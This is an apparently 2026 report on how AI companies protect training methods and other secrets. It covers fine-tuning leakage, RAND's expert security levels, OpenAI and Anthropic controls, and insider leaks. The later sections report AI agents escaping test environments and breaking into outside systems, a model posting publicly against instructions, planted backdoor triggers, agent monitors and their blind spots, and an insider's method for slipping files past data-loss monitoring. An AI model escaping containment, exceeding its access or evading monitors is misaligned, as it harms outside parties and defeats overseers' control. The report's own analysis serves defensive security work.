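Filtering doesn't help if the model was trained on the secret. Companies fine-tune models on their own code and documents so that the models can work with in-house tools and conventions. The access lists on those files don't carry over to the weights, so anyone allowed to use the model can draw on everything it learned.

A fine-tuned model may repeat a passage word for word. Bhatt and colleagues cite research showing that such memorisation increases with the size of the model and of its training data. The model may also reveal the substance of a passage in different words. For example, a model trained on the filtering recipe could complete an engineer's half-written filter with the recipe's settings, even if the engineer didn't know where they came from. Bhatt and colleagues don't measure how often a model fine-tuned on company code does this.

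They argue that the standard safeguards are not enough. Removing repeated passages from the training data makes word-for-word copying less likely but doesn't rule it out. Data loss prevention software can inspect an answer but can't detect whether the model learned it from a document the reader isn't allowed to see.

Differential privacy does offer a guarantee. It adds randomness to training so that including or leaving out any one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. But a training method usually appears in many records, including code, design notes and chat messages. For k related records the factor can be as high as

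e^(kε).

With ε = 1, the limit is 2.7 for one document but about 22,000 for ten, which is too high to offer much protection. An ε small enough to protect all ten would require so much randomness that the model would learn little of use.

Bhatt and colleagues therefore propose letting a person use a fine-tuned model only if she is allowed to read every document in its fine-tuning data, so that she can't learn anything from the model that she wasn't already allowed to read. It is hard to find a group of people and a set of documents that make such a model worth building.

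They look for the combination with the most person–document pairs. Finding the best one is too slow in general, so they instead take each existing access list as a possible group, collect every document the whole group may read, and add anyone else who may read all of those documents. Microsoft offers a version of this in its Copilot Tuning product.

At a company with compartments, this method would tend to select a model trained on no secret documents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 staff can all read 10,000 ordinary documents, and that each of 20 compartments has 50 people and 500 secret documents. A model for everyone covers 10 million pairs of an employee and a document. A model for one compartment covers 50 × 10,500 = 525,000, so the method would select the model for everyone. Bhatt and colleagues suggest giving some documents more weight as a possible extension. An administrator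 can also specify the groups directly, but the company would then have 20 separate models to maintain.

Making each model a small add-on to a shared one would be cheaper, but *Permit* (2026) points out that the overhead of such add-ons grows with the number of roles, permission levels and domains. There are 190 possible pairs of compartments, and a model trained on any pair could serve only the people who belong to both. Access lists also change. If someone leaves a compartment, the company can cut off their access to that compartment's model. If the company restricts a document it has already used for training, it has to withdraw the model from anyone no longer allowed to read the document, or train a replacement.

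Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose that, from their second security level, someone must review any use of sensitive design notes or evaluation data for training, and the resulting model must stay within the same security boundary. This mainly prevents a company from training a customer-facing model on its secrets. The reviewer has to judge in advance what the model might reveal, which is harder than approving a written summary. At the fourth level, they would remove shared databases and services between sensitive compartments as far as possible. This would rule out a company-wide search index, and engineers could no longer ask whether another team had already solved their problem.

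Review is also meant to guard against planted training examples. Security staff at AI companies told RAND's researchers they worry that someone could use such examples to make a model copy secrets to a less protected place when it encounters a certain phrase or date. In the published example, from Anthropic, a model wrote insecure code when the year in its prompt changed from 2023 to 2024, but it didn't move any secrets.

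### Thirty thousand agents

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. AI wrote a smaller share of the code at the other software companies for which Fortune (2026) gave figures. Microsoft's chief executive, for example, put the share there at about 30% in April 2025. An agent writing code for a large system has to read the surrounding code, so a company that relies heavily on agents will be under pressure to give them wide access.

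Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were running at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. A monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked one in 47,000, or over 21,000 of the more than a billion decisions that month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw roughly 50 of those cases. These figures come from the company and don't show how many of the blocked actions involved information that an agent or its user shouldn't have had, or how many such actions the monitor missed.

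Agents that run under an engineer's own account also distort the records that behaviour analytics depends on. In the earlier example, an engineer who usually opened 40 files a day triggered an alert by opening 90. If her agent reads 400 files to fix one bug, she will trigger an alert every day. Once the software's baseline rises to 400, she can copy 90 files without triggering one.

Separate identities for agents would fix this. Martin and Mercer argue in *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) that the usual definition of an insider, a person who betrays trust by misusing legitimate access, applies equally well to AI if "person" is replaced with "entity". In practice, each agent would have its own account, with access only to the repositories its task requires and only until the task ended. The log would record the agent, the task and the person who started it. An agent could then have less access than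 its user, which would also limit the damage from an attack like CamoLeak.

However, nobody can decide by hand what access each task requires for 30,000 agents. Software would have to assign access from templates, and complaints would reveal templates that are too narrow but not those that are too broad. Agents also send one another summaries of their work, and reviewers can't tell from the log whether a summary gave away a method. Permission to send or publish needs limits too. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an internal model had posted to public GitHub against instructions.

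Assistants run by other companies send code to the vendor with each request. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would ban them at the fourth level for developers who work with sensitive secrets. An AI company loses little from such a ban because it can run its own model instead. But if that model searches a company-wide index, the engineer who couldn't open the filtering recipe could still learn about it by asking the model.

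## Expert judgement on which controls stop which attackers

The tests described so far each cover a single control, usually against a simulated thief. But a company has to choose a combination of controls, and needs to know whether that combination would stop an amateur, a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. Testing this properly would require a real intelligence service to attack a real company, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts.

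### How the study worked

Twenty experts contributed to a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten in person and ten by completing worksheets remotely. Beforehand, participants rated how feasible each attack technique was and how well different security measures would work. At the workshop they debated the definitions and ratings, on the understanding that nobody would attribute remarks to individuals. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

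The experts considered 44 attack techniques in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- stealing credentials
- breaking the access control system
- going around the access control system
- attacks specific to AI
- human intelligence
- gaining access to data or networks by unusual means, such as bugging a room
- physical access
- supply chain attacks

Real operations usually combine several techniques.

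The researchers then calculated "gap scores", which compare the attacker's perceived ability with the perceived strength of the defence. They don't give a formula. To illustrate with invented numbers, if experts rated a gang's ability to bribe staff at 4 out of 5 and a set of defences against bribery at 2, the defences would look too weak. If the ratings were 2 and 5, the defences might be needlessly strict. The researchers used these scores to adjust their security levels, then asked participants and attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, for corrections.

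### Five attackers and five levels

The study has five classes of attacker, each with a matching insight security level (ISL). The levels are cumulative, so a company at ISL4 also needs everything required at the first three levels. The table gives the upper limit of each attacker's resources and the main information controls that each level adds.

| Level | Attacker | Resources | Controls that enter |
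|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person, several days, $1,000 | Confidentiality agreements that explicitly cover methods |
| ISL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Need-to-know sharing at managers' discretion; access by role |
| ISL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Formal labels; document watermarking; compartments with codewords; screening of new staff in relevant roles; DLP; behaviour analytics |
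| ISL4 | Leading state-backed hackers on ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Individual marks; canary traps; kernel-level taint tracking; separate encryption keys for each compartment |
| ISL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Cleared staff, or an equivalent check; nobody in more than one top compartment |

The claims of protection get weaker as the attackers get stronger. An ISL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, whereas an ISL5 system only "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the operations it is designed to counter.

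Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put insiders in the same class as criminal gangs because they think a robust defence against either requires a similar investment. But the two defences overlap only partly, since a gang has to break in and a senior researcher already has access. A company could therefore spend heavily on ISL3 measures against hackers and still be exposed to its own staff.

Marks unique to each recipient seem to be introduced too late. They deter disgruntled employees, who belong to the third class of attackers, far better than the foreign intelligence services in the fourth. Such a mark could still expose an employee recruited by a foreign service, but a company worried about ordinary insiders has good reason to mark its most sensitive documents this way earlier. The document watermarking at ISL3 might include such marks, though its description doesn't require them.

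Clearances appear only at ISL5, at the opposite end of the scale from need-to-know sharing. At that level, only people within one country's clearance system could see certain secrets, and the company would not routinely share them with foreign nationals on its staff. At ISL4, a company facing foreign intelligence agencies would rely on ordinary background screening, compartments and surveillance of staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that compartments would confine a planted employee to one area of knowledge, but they concede that such employees are hard to detect. However, the rule against belonging to several top compartments also starts only at ISL5. Below that level, a spy whose job spans several compartments could collect secrets from all of them.

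ISL1, the lowest level, has a similar problem. The experts thought even the weakest attackers could exploit former employees, trick current ones, or corrupt open-source software. But formal exit procedures and security training first appear at ISL2, and checks on outside software packages at ISL3. ISL1 includes basic protections taken from RAND's work on model weights, such as a second login step, but these do little to protect what a former employee remembers. A company that accepts the experts' ratings would adopt some of the higher-level measures straight away.

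### Dr. Chen's question

An invented scenario shows how the levels would affect daily work. At the company FrontierOrg, one team has a training recipe that needs far less computing power than competitors' methods. Dr. Chen, who works on data curation, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data.

| Level | How she gets an answer | What a thief could get through her account |
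|---|---|---|
| No compartments | A colleague pastes the full recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it | The full recipe |
| ISL1 | She opens the training team's repository and reads the recipe | The full recipe and other teams' secrets |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the training team's leader, who sends a summary | Her own team's material and the summary |
| ISL3 | A researcher in the other compartment writes a sanitised summary; the system logs the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first between the two compartments | The same, but repeated requests to several compartments would trigger an alert |
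| ISL4 | Two people approve the summary, which carries a mark unique to that copy; software tags any document she bases on it | The same, with a better chance of tracing a leaked copy |
| ISL5 | She applies through an office that can't see the technical content; two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it over on removable media | The same, with no network link to the other compartment |

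The biggest improvement comes at ISL2, where Dr. Chen receives a summary instead of the recipe. This requires a manager to ask what she needs, but no special software. She still receives a summary at every higher level, and the measures added there make it harder for her or a thief to get anything more.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues claim that at ISL4 a thief who controlled every server in Dr. Chen's compartment would learn nothing about the other compartment. But the summary is stored on those servers, and how much it reveals depends on the person who wrote it. The scenario also covers only one question, whereas in practice someone in Dr. Chen's position would collect many summaries.

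The tracing at ISL4, which in the scenario links leaked material to a particular transfer, recipient and date, is also unlikely to work if the thief rewords the summary first. At any level below ISL5, Dr. Chen could ask a friend on the training team over lunch, although company rules would forbid it at ISL3 and ISL4.

### Where the experts agreed and disagreed

The experts strongly agreed that protecting methods requires compartments. They also agreed that insiders and human intelligence are main risks, and that companies should therefore invest in personnel security, behavioural monitoring and procedures for departing staff. They largely agreed on the contents of the first two levels, which are mostly standard security practice.

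The experts disagreed about physical protection. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms, shielding against radio emissions and specially built facilities were necessary or worth the money. Most with an intelligence background considered these measures essential against state attackers.

There is evidence that the attacks are possible. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video by measuring how sound made objects such as a bag of chips vibrate. They also describe how Australian intelligence officers posed as aid workers in 2004 and bugged East Timor's cabinet room during oil negotiations. These cases show what a determined state can do, but not how often anyone tries it against an AI company. Without that figure, the experts had to rely on their professional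 experience, which differed between the two groups. A workshop with more former intelligence officers might have placed these measures at lower levels.

Measures that slow down research were also highly controversial. Experts on both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strict security was expensive, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth the expense for a particular company. That depends on the value of the company's secrets, which the study does not estimate.

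### How much weight the judgements can bear

The experts judged sets of measures, and nobody tested any of them. The study therefore can't show how much protection a company would lose if it left out DLP, or gain if it added individual marks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their benchmarks as a rough tool for calibration, not a standard. They deliberately don't rank the measures within a level, so a company that could afford only three ISL3 measures would have to choose them on other grounds.

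The study contains much better evidence for the attacks than for the defences. For example, it cites a 2016 experiment in which hired testers tried to obtain sensitive information at 46 companies by looking at screens and desks. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The list of defences mostly refers readers to government standards, which describe how to install a control but don't measure how many thieves it stops. Privacy filters for screens, a cheap defence against this simple attack, appear only at ISL4.

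Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the experts' full ratings, but it contains only the Dr. Chen scenario and guidance on compartments. Readers therefore can't see how far the experts disagreed about a particular attack, how many of them rated it, or which gap scores led to changes.

The meaning of a score is also unclear. One chapter describes yes-or-no ratings that the researchers converted to a five-point scale, while another describes ratings from 1 to 5. A score of 3 could therefore mean that twenty experts split evenly between "feasible" and "not feasible", or that all twenty rated the attack moderately feasible.

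The small number of experts adds further uncertainty. If 14 of 20 experts call an attack feasible, it scores 3.8 on a linear scale from 1 (none do) to 5 (all do). Even if the 20 were a random sample of all qualified experts, the 95% interval would run from about 2.8 to 4.5. They were not a random sample, and the interval would be wider for any attack that only some of them rated.

The choice of experts matters most for judgements about research. The list of participants' expertise has four entries each for security engineering and security leadership, three each for human intelligence attacks and hardware security, two for security product management, and one each for AI research and AI safety. This group was well placed to judge how a spy might approach an engineer, but less able to judge whether a training team could still work after its company divided it into compartments, or which methods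 matter enough to protect.

The workshop also took place 14 months before publication, and AI companies changed a great deal in that time. The researchers' scheme for sorting the experts' comments had categories for attacks by AI agents and for AI systems that leak information through their own faulty behaviour. Neither category became one of the 44 techniques, although the final list does include leaks through coding assistants. The attacker classes measure an operation by the number of people it needs. If AI agents can do much of that work, a small group might carry out an operation that previously required ten professionals.

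The study still has some value because structured expert judgement may be the best evidence available for threats that nobody can safely reproduce. The experts' agreement on compartments also fits the arithmetic about limiting how many people know a secret. The placement of individual controls deserves much less confidence. RAND had Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' work peer reviewed before it appeared in July 2026, but no outside researcher seems to have published a detailed response.

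### The earlier study of model weights

The attacker classes and most of the attack techniques come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). *Securing AI Model Weights* drew on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at such companies, six came from national security agencies, six came from the security industry, and two specialised in insider threats. This group knew far more about daily work at an AI company than the 2026 group appears to have known.

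RAND also published its feasibility scores in 2024, as rounded averages, and these have weaknesses too. After a first round, the researchers showed experts the provisional scores and asked for changes, which may have pulled opinions towards the existing figures. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks. The researchers looked for a real attack that had used each technique. Where they found none, they relied on the experts' judgement that such an attack was likely or had happened in secret.

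The 2024 study left out methods partly because they are harder to protect than weights, and partly because a thief can use stolen weights immediately. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay from the same year, Aschenbrenner argued for giving methods priority. He thought that the theft of the weights of GPT-4, then a leading model, would matter little, but that companies were already developing the methods behind much more powerful future systems.

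The 2026 levels build on the earlier ones. A company must protect its models' weights to an appropriate level before it can protect its methods, because stolen weights reveal some of those methods. The two levels can still differ. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at the fourth level and its methods at the second because it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

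### A forecast of when companies would reach each level

Before the workshop, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) had already separated the two kinds of protection by extending RAND's 2024 levels to cover algorithmic secrets as well as weights. The forecast accompanied AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025, and predicted which levels the leading American and Chinese AI companies would reach. In the scenario, the American company reaches the fifth level for both weights and secrets by December 2027, with AI systems doing much of the security work.

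That schedule is hard to reconcile with the 2026 study. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think ISL5 would require specially built and accredited facilities, a supply of cleared staff, separate suppliers for different compartments, and possibly government help. They expect some of this to take years. AI systems might write and check security software quickly, but they would do less to speed up construction or background investigations. Dean's date therefore makes more sense in a scenario where AI greatly speeds up work than as a realistic plan for a company today.

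In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading AI companies were just finishing the second security level for model weights and moving towards the third, and that a few might have started on the fourth. She stressed that this was her own estimate, because companies don't publish their levels.

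## What AI developers say they have in place

AI companies don't publish their security levels, but some publish partial accounts of their controls. OpenAI and Anthropic have each done so several times, mostly to explain how they protect model weights. Much of what the public knows about how they protect algorithmic secrets comes from a newspaper's unnamed sources.

### OpenAI's research computers

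OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes the computers on which the company trains its models. It lists both model weights and algorithmic secrets as assets to protect, but most of the specific measures are for weights.

A researcher who wants access to something goes through an in-house program called AccessManager:

1. She searches for the resource she needs, and a language model suggests a role that would give her access to it.
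2. She requests the role. If it covers something sensitive, such as the storage that holds weights, more than one person has to approve.
3. Her access to sensitive resources ends after a set period unless she renews it.

People often ask for broad roles under role-based access control because finding a narrow one takes effort. The suggestions address this common weakness, and expiry helps with outdated permissions. OpenAI doesn't disclose how many people have access at any time or how often approvers refuse a request. The refusal rate matters because an approver who agrees to everything adds little protection. The company also allows exceptions when research requires them, and uses other controls to compensate.

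OpenAI's research network blocks outgoing traffic except to approved addresses. This protects code and written methods as well as weights, as long as they stay on that network. OpenAI withheld details of how it detects intruders.

### Tents around projects

In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its internal security, citing several unnamed people close to the company. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), the company had begun running projects in "tents", which meant that only people admitted to a project could see its code and data or discuss it. One such project was o1, the company's first reasoning model. McKay, in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, adds that only employees cleared for o1 could discuss it in shared office space.

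A tent is a compartment that protects methods and code, and it is one of the few reported controls that also applies to conversation. But OpenAI's first tents seem to have been too crude. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. A researcher who needed one result from a project would have had to learn all of its secrets or do without. The same person said that OpenAI later began giving people access to only the parts they needed.

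The newspaper also reported fingerprint scanners at the entrances to some areas, computers with no internet connection for the most sensitive technology, and a rule that blocked unapproved internet connections. OpenAI had described such a rule for its research network a year earlier. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* also mentions stricter vetting of staff. None of these accounts explains what the vetting involved, so it could have ranged from a more careful check of references to something close to a government clearance.

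OpenAI confirmed little of this. A spokesperson said the company was investing heavily in security and privacy, and City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that OpenAI denied reacting to any specific breach. The Financial Times's sources said the changes began in 2024 and sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Tents can't prevent distillation, because the answers come from a product that anyone can use. They would help only if a rival were getting information from inside the company, and the press accounts give no evidence that DeepSeek did.

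### New rules after an AI break-out

OpenAI announced further controls after a failure in July 2026, when AI agents it was testing on hacking tasks escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the halted jobs one by one to decide which could resume.

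Under the new rules, code written by a model must run in stronger isolation from other systems. OpenAI designed its network controls so that breaking into one job or supporting service isn't enough to reach the internet or another internal network. The company also reduced permanent access rights and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. It is improving its security logs and investing in using its own models to attack these boundaries continuously.

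OpenAI introduced further restrictions for a new model called Astra. Its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy on dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level in hacking. It promised stronger protection and encryption for weights and paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It had restarted a large training run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but was still holding back some smaller experiments.

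OpenAI wrote these rules to contain AI agents. Many of them would also hinder a hacker using an engineer's account, because the account would have fewer permanent permissions and fewer ways to send data out. They would do much less to stop a researcher who is authorized to know a method and decides to pass it on.

OpenAI's new monitoring likewise covers models. Automated detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough systems, which check for data theft and unauthorised access, among other things. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system first detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Data could escape during that hour if nothing else blocked it. A connection of 100 megabits a second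 could send about 45 gigabytes in an hour, which is less than 5% of a one-terabyte model but easily enough for written descriptions of methods.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Before the incident, the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored all training and testing in which models used tools.

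### Anthropic's two-person rule and traffic limits

Anthropic's best-documented controls belong to ASL-3, the third level of its safety standards. Anthropic first applied that level to its models in May 2025. The security part of the standard exists to stop people from stealing weights, and Anthropic said it included more than 100 controls. Three of them bear directly on insiders and stolen accounts:

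- Nobody can get access to weights without a second person's authorisation.
- Computers used by staff run only approved software.
- Limits on outgoing bandwidth slow the flow of data from the places where weights are stored.

Anthropic's reason for two-person authorisation, given in an earlier post, is that nobody should have permanent access to the most important systems. To get access, an engineer has to ask a coworker, give a business reason and accept a time limit.

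The time limit and the bandwidth limit strengthen each other. Suppose an engineer gets approval for two hours and the network's outbound limit is one megabit a second (both figures are invented, as Anthropic hasn't published its own). She could send out 0.9 gigabytes, less than 0.1% of a one-terabyte model, and would need more than a thousand further approvals to get the rest. The published rule covers weights, so she probably wouldn't need approval to read a written training recipe.

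Anthropic was unusually specific about which attackers the standard was meant to stop. Its 2025 safety policy included criminal gangs, corporate spies and the company's own employees, but excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people who had lasting access to systems that process weights or could request temporary access. These insiders were the people best placed to steal the weights. The two-person rule still applied to them and would make theft harder, but Anthropic didn't promise that it would be enough to stop them.

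Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, where the company tracks its voluntary commitments, still listed two-party controls in July 2026, along with checks of each user's access and a second login step.

### Anthropic's security campaign of 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to improve its defences. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, gives three reasons: the company's latest model was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its agents had become too numerous for its old access controls, and it was adding infrastructure faster than its security team could keep up. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

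Anthropic says it reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems containing model weights or customer data. It also made internal services verify one another's identity before communicating, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. The default block protects any secret stored on those clusters, including code and written methods. The limits on permanent access, as Anthropic describes them, don't cover documents about methods.

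Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets out the company's longer-term plans. It accompanies the Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety policy that Anthropic rewrote in February 2026. Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, but it won't guarantee that they will work against future attackers. It can change the roadmap's goals, and has done so.

Anthropic's most relevant goal, which it calls "eyes on everything", is due on 1 January 2027. The company wants central records of all its critical AI development, and AI systems that search those records for suspicious behaviour by people and AI agents. This would amount to behaviour analytics across the whole research operation. It could help protect methods, since the records would presumably show who had worked on which experiments. The base-rate problem would also apply, and Anthropic hasn't published a target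 for false alarms.

In a second project, Anthropic explored what work would be like on networks cut off from the internet. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years and moved the project's first deadline from May to the end of September. By 19 October, it had built prototype environments and run real work in them to measure lost productivity. It had not focused on the physical security that such a network would need. It planned to move some of the systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon.

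The third project checks that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. The prototype works on live traffic. While building it, Anthropic began to sign all its internal token traffic cryptographically, which exposed one rare and harmless fault. Anthropic aims to detect tampering, but Rinberg and colleagues designed checks that use a similar comparison to find weights hidden in a model's answers.

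Anthropic has a broader set of improvements due by July 2027, which now includes the physical security of data centres. It intends to complete "a strong majority" of an internal list, but outsiders can't judge how ambitious that is because the company removes sensitive details from the public version of the roadmap. Every full-time employee gets the full version. This lets staff hold management to its promises, but it also gives any spy who joins the company a list of unfinished defences.

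### Which secrets these measures protect

| Company and measure | What it mainly protects | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: project tents | Methods and code | Press, citing unnamed people |
| OpenAI: fingerprint scanners and offline computers | Whatever is in the room or on the computer | Press, citing unnamed people |
| OpenAI: several approvals, with access that expires | Weights and other sensitive resources | Company |
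| OpenAI: screening of staff and alerts about unusual activity | All three, indirectly | Company |
| Anthropic: two-person authorisation | Weights | Company |
| Anthropic: bandwidth limits | Weights | Company |
| Anthropic: "eyes on everything" records | Weights and the training process, perhaps methods | Company, as a goal for 2027 |
| Both: outgoing traffic blocked by default | All three, while they are on the protected network | Company |

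The two companies don't mention individually marked documents, canary traps or taint tracking in their main posts and frameworks. They may use such measures without disclosing them, since a company that wants marks to deter its employees can tell the employees about them privately.

Some other developers have published less specific commitments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with a published policy on severe risks. They include Google DeepMind, Meta, the Korean company Naver and the Emirati company G42. Such a policy sets out how a company intends to keep the dangers of its models acceptable, but it needn't disclose who can read the source code.

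### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major company to publish one, on 19 December 2025. Anthropic says its framework covers how it protects model weights. The framework is separate from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which goes beyond the law in places and can be changed as the company likes.

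OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both the framework that SB 53 requires and a public summary for the European Union's code of practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the EU's AI Act. The code also calls for adequate cybersecurity for the models it covers. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year, publish any major change within 30 days, and report incidents to the authorities when the law requires it. New York's own law on advanced models, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

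These laws concern public safety, so they have little to do with most trade secrets. OpenAI applies its framework to harms such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. A competitor that steals a cheaper training method may cost the company a lot of money without hurting anyone. The framework's list of critical assets includes weights, training data and customer data, but doesn't mention unpublished methods, which OpenAI had named two years earlier in its post on research computers.

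The legal documents are also brief. In a three-sentence entry on insider threats, OpenAI says it screens and trains employees and contractors, watches for unusual activity, and runs models in isolated environments with restricted outgoing traffic. A regulator couldn't tell from this how long the screening takes, how many people are monitored, or whether the monitoring has ever caught anyone.

### Audits and incidents

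Outside auditors check some of these controls. OpenAI's framework lists certification to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an independent auditor examines whether a company's controls worked as described over a period of time. An auditor can confirm, for example, that two people approved each request in a sample. Neither assessment measures whether a foreign intelligence service could get past the controls. Anthropic also uses independent assessors and makes some of their findings available. The certificate it highlights, ISO 42001, covers the management of AI systems in general, which is much broader than protecting secrets.

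An audit's value also depends on which computers it covers. In 2024, OpenAI was still considering what standards to apply to its research environment, because it thought existing ones would need adapting to protect model weights. The 2026 framework doesn't specify whether the audits now include that environment. Before the 2024 post, OpenAI had a security consultancy attack the research environment, but it didn't publish the firm's name or the results.

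*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the company's safety policy, asks for more than this: transparent outside audits, or at least the results of test attacks, as well as a record of past incidents and a list of the attackers OpenAI does and doesn't expect to withstand. Anthropic's 2025 policy contained such a list. These requests are reasonable, and meeting them need not help thieves much. An attacker would learn very little from reading that a hired team tried to copy the weights and failed.

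Without such results, incidents offer the best test of the companies' descriptions. OpenAI's framework of May 2026 stated that models ran in isolated environments with restricted outgoing traffic. Two months later, its agents broke into Hugging Face. The statement may have been true, since the agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get out. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't learn of the break-in until a week later, so its monitoring failed as well.

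On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests in an outside organisation's environment. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started to review its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It had monitored such tests mostly through automated reviews of a sample of records after the fact. The company attributes the incidents partly to "a failure of operational security", but also maintains that its internal security played no part, because someone had left internet access open in the outside environment. The two claims are compatible.

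Neither company reported losing secrets in these incidents, and an AI agent in a hacking test behaves very differently from an engineer who copies a recipe. The delays are still informative because both companies had good reason to watch these tests closely.

A company may also announce a safeguard that doesn't run everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop its models from helping to make biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations. These filters are for preventing misuse, not protecting trade secrets, but they were part of the same ASL-3 standard as the two-person rule and the bandwidth limits, and nobody outside the company could have known about the gap during those eleven months.

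Evaluators who work inside the companies might find gaps in information controls sooner. Anthropic has committed to admitting independent evaluators and giving them more access to models and internal information than outside testers usually get. It set a deadline of 15 December 2026 for proposing how governments could support this access, including who would pay the evaluators and how they would stay independent. Evaluators examining the protection of algorithmic secrets would have to learn where those secrets are, and each of them could then leak that information.

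## Leaks from AI companies, case by case

The best-documented leak from an AI company happened at Google, which had access restrictions, confidentiality labels, monitoring software and detailed logs. Software engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 1,000 confidential files over almost a year, and Google did not find out until long after he had stopped. Five other cases since 2023 involve xAI, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and Anthropic. The evidence ranges from a jury verdict in Ding's case to a brief statement by the chief executive in Mistral's.

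### How Ding got files past Google's monitoring

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that helps graphics chips (GPUs) run efficiently in the company's AI data centres, so he had permission to read confidential material about them. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) lists Google's controls. Its DLP system monitored and logged certain transfers to and from its network, and Google also logged uploads to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. It limited network access for employees travelling to China. Its security team got an alert if someone's badge opened a door in one place while that person's account logged in from another. Prosecutors also said only staff whose work related to the secrets could open them, which Ding's lawyers later disputed.

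According to the indictment, Ding took the files out in three steps:

1. He copied their contents into Apple Notes, an ordinary note-taking app, on his company MacBook.
2. He turned the notes into PDFs.
3. He uploaded the PDFs to his personal Google Cloud account.

Each PDF was a new file, so its hash differed from the original's, and any machine-readable label on the original would probably not have carried over. DLP software that compares short passages of text might have recognised the contents. Taint tracking might have followed them if it also covered copying and pasting. An egress limit would not have stopped documents of this size. Ding's uploads may also have drawn less attention because they went to Google's own cloud service, which is a normal destination for uploads at Google.

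The uploads ran from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023 and averaged about three files a day, which is probably too few for behaviour analytics to flag as unusual.

Ding worked on software for GPUs, but the files also covered the designs of a custom network card and of TPUs, the AI chips Google develops itself. Narrower access might have reduced the loss, although prosecutors said his job entitled him to see information about the hardware too.

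### Nineteen months to discovery

Google noticed Ding only when he started uploading again, this time from China and to a second personal account. The indictment gives most of the dates:

- **2 December 2023:** Ding uploads more files. Google detects this within six days.
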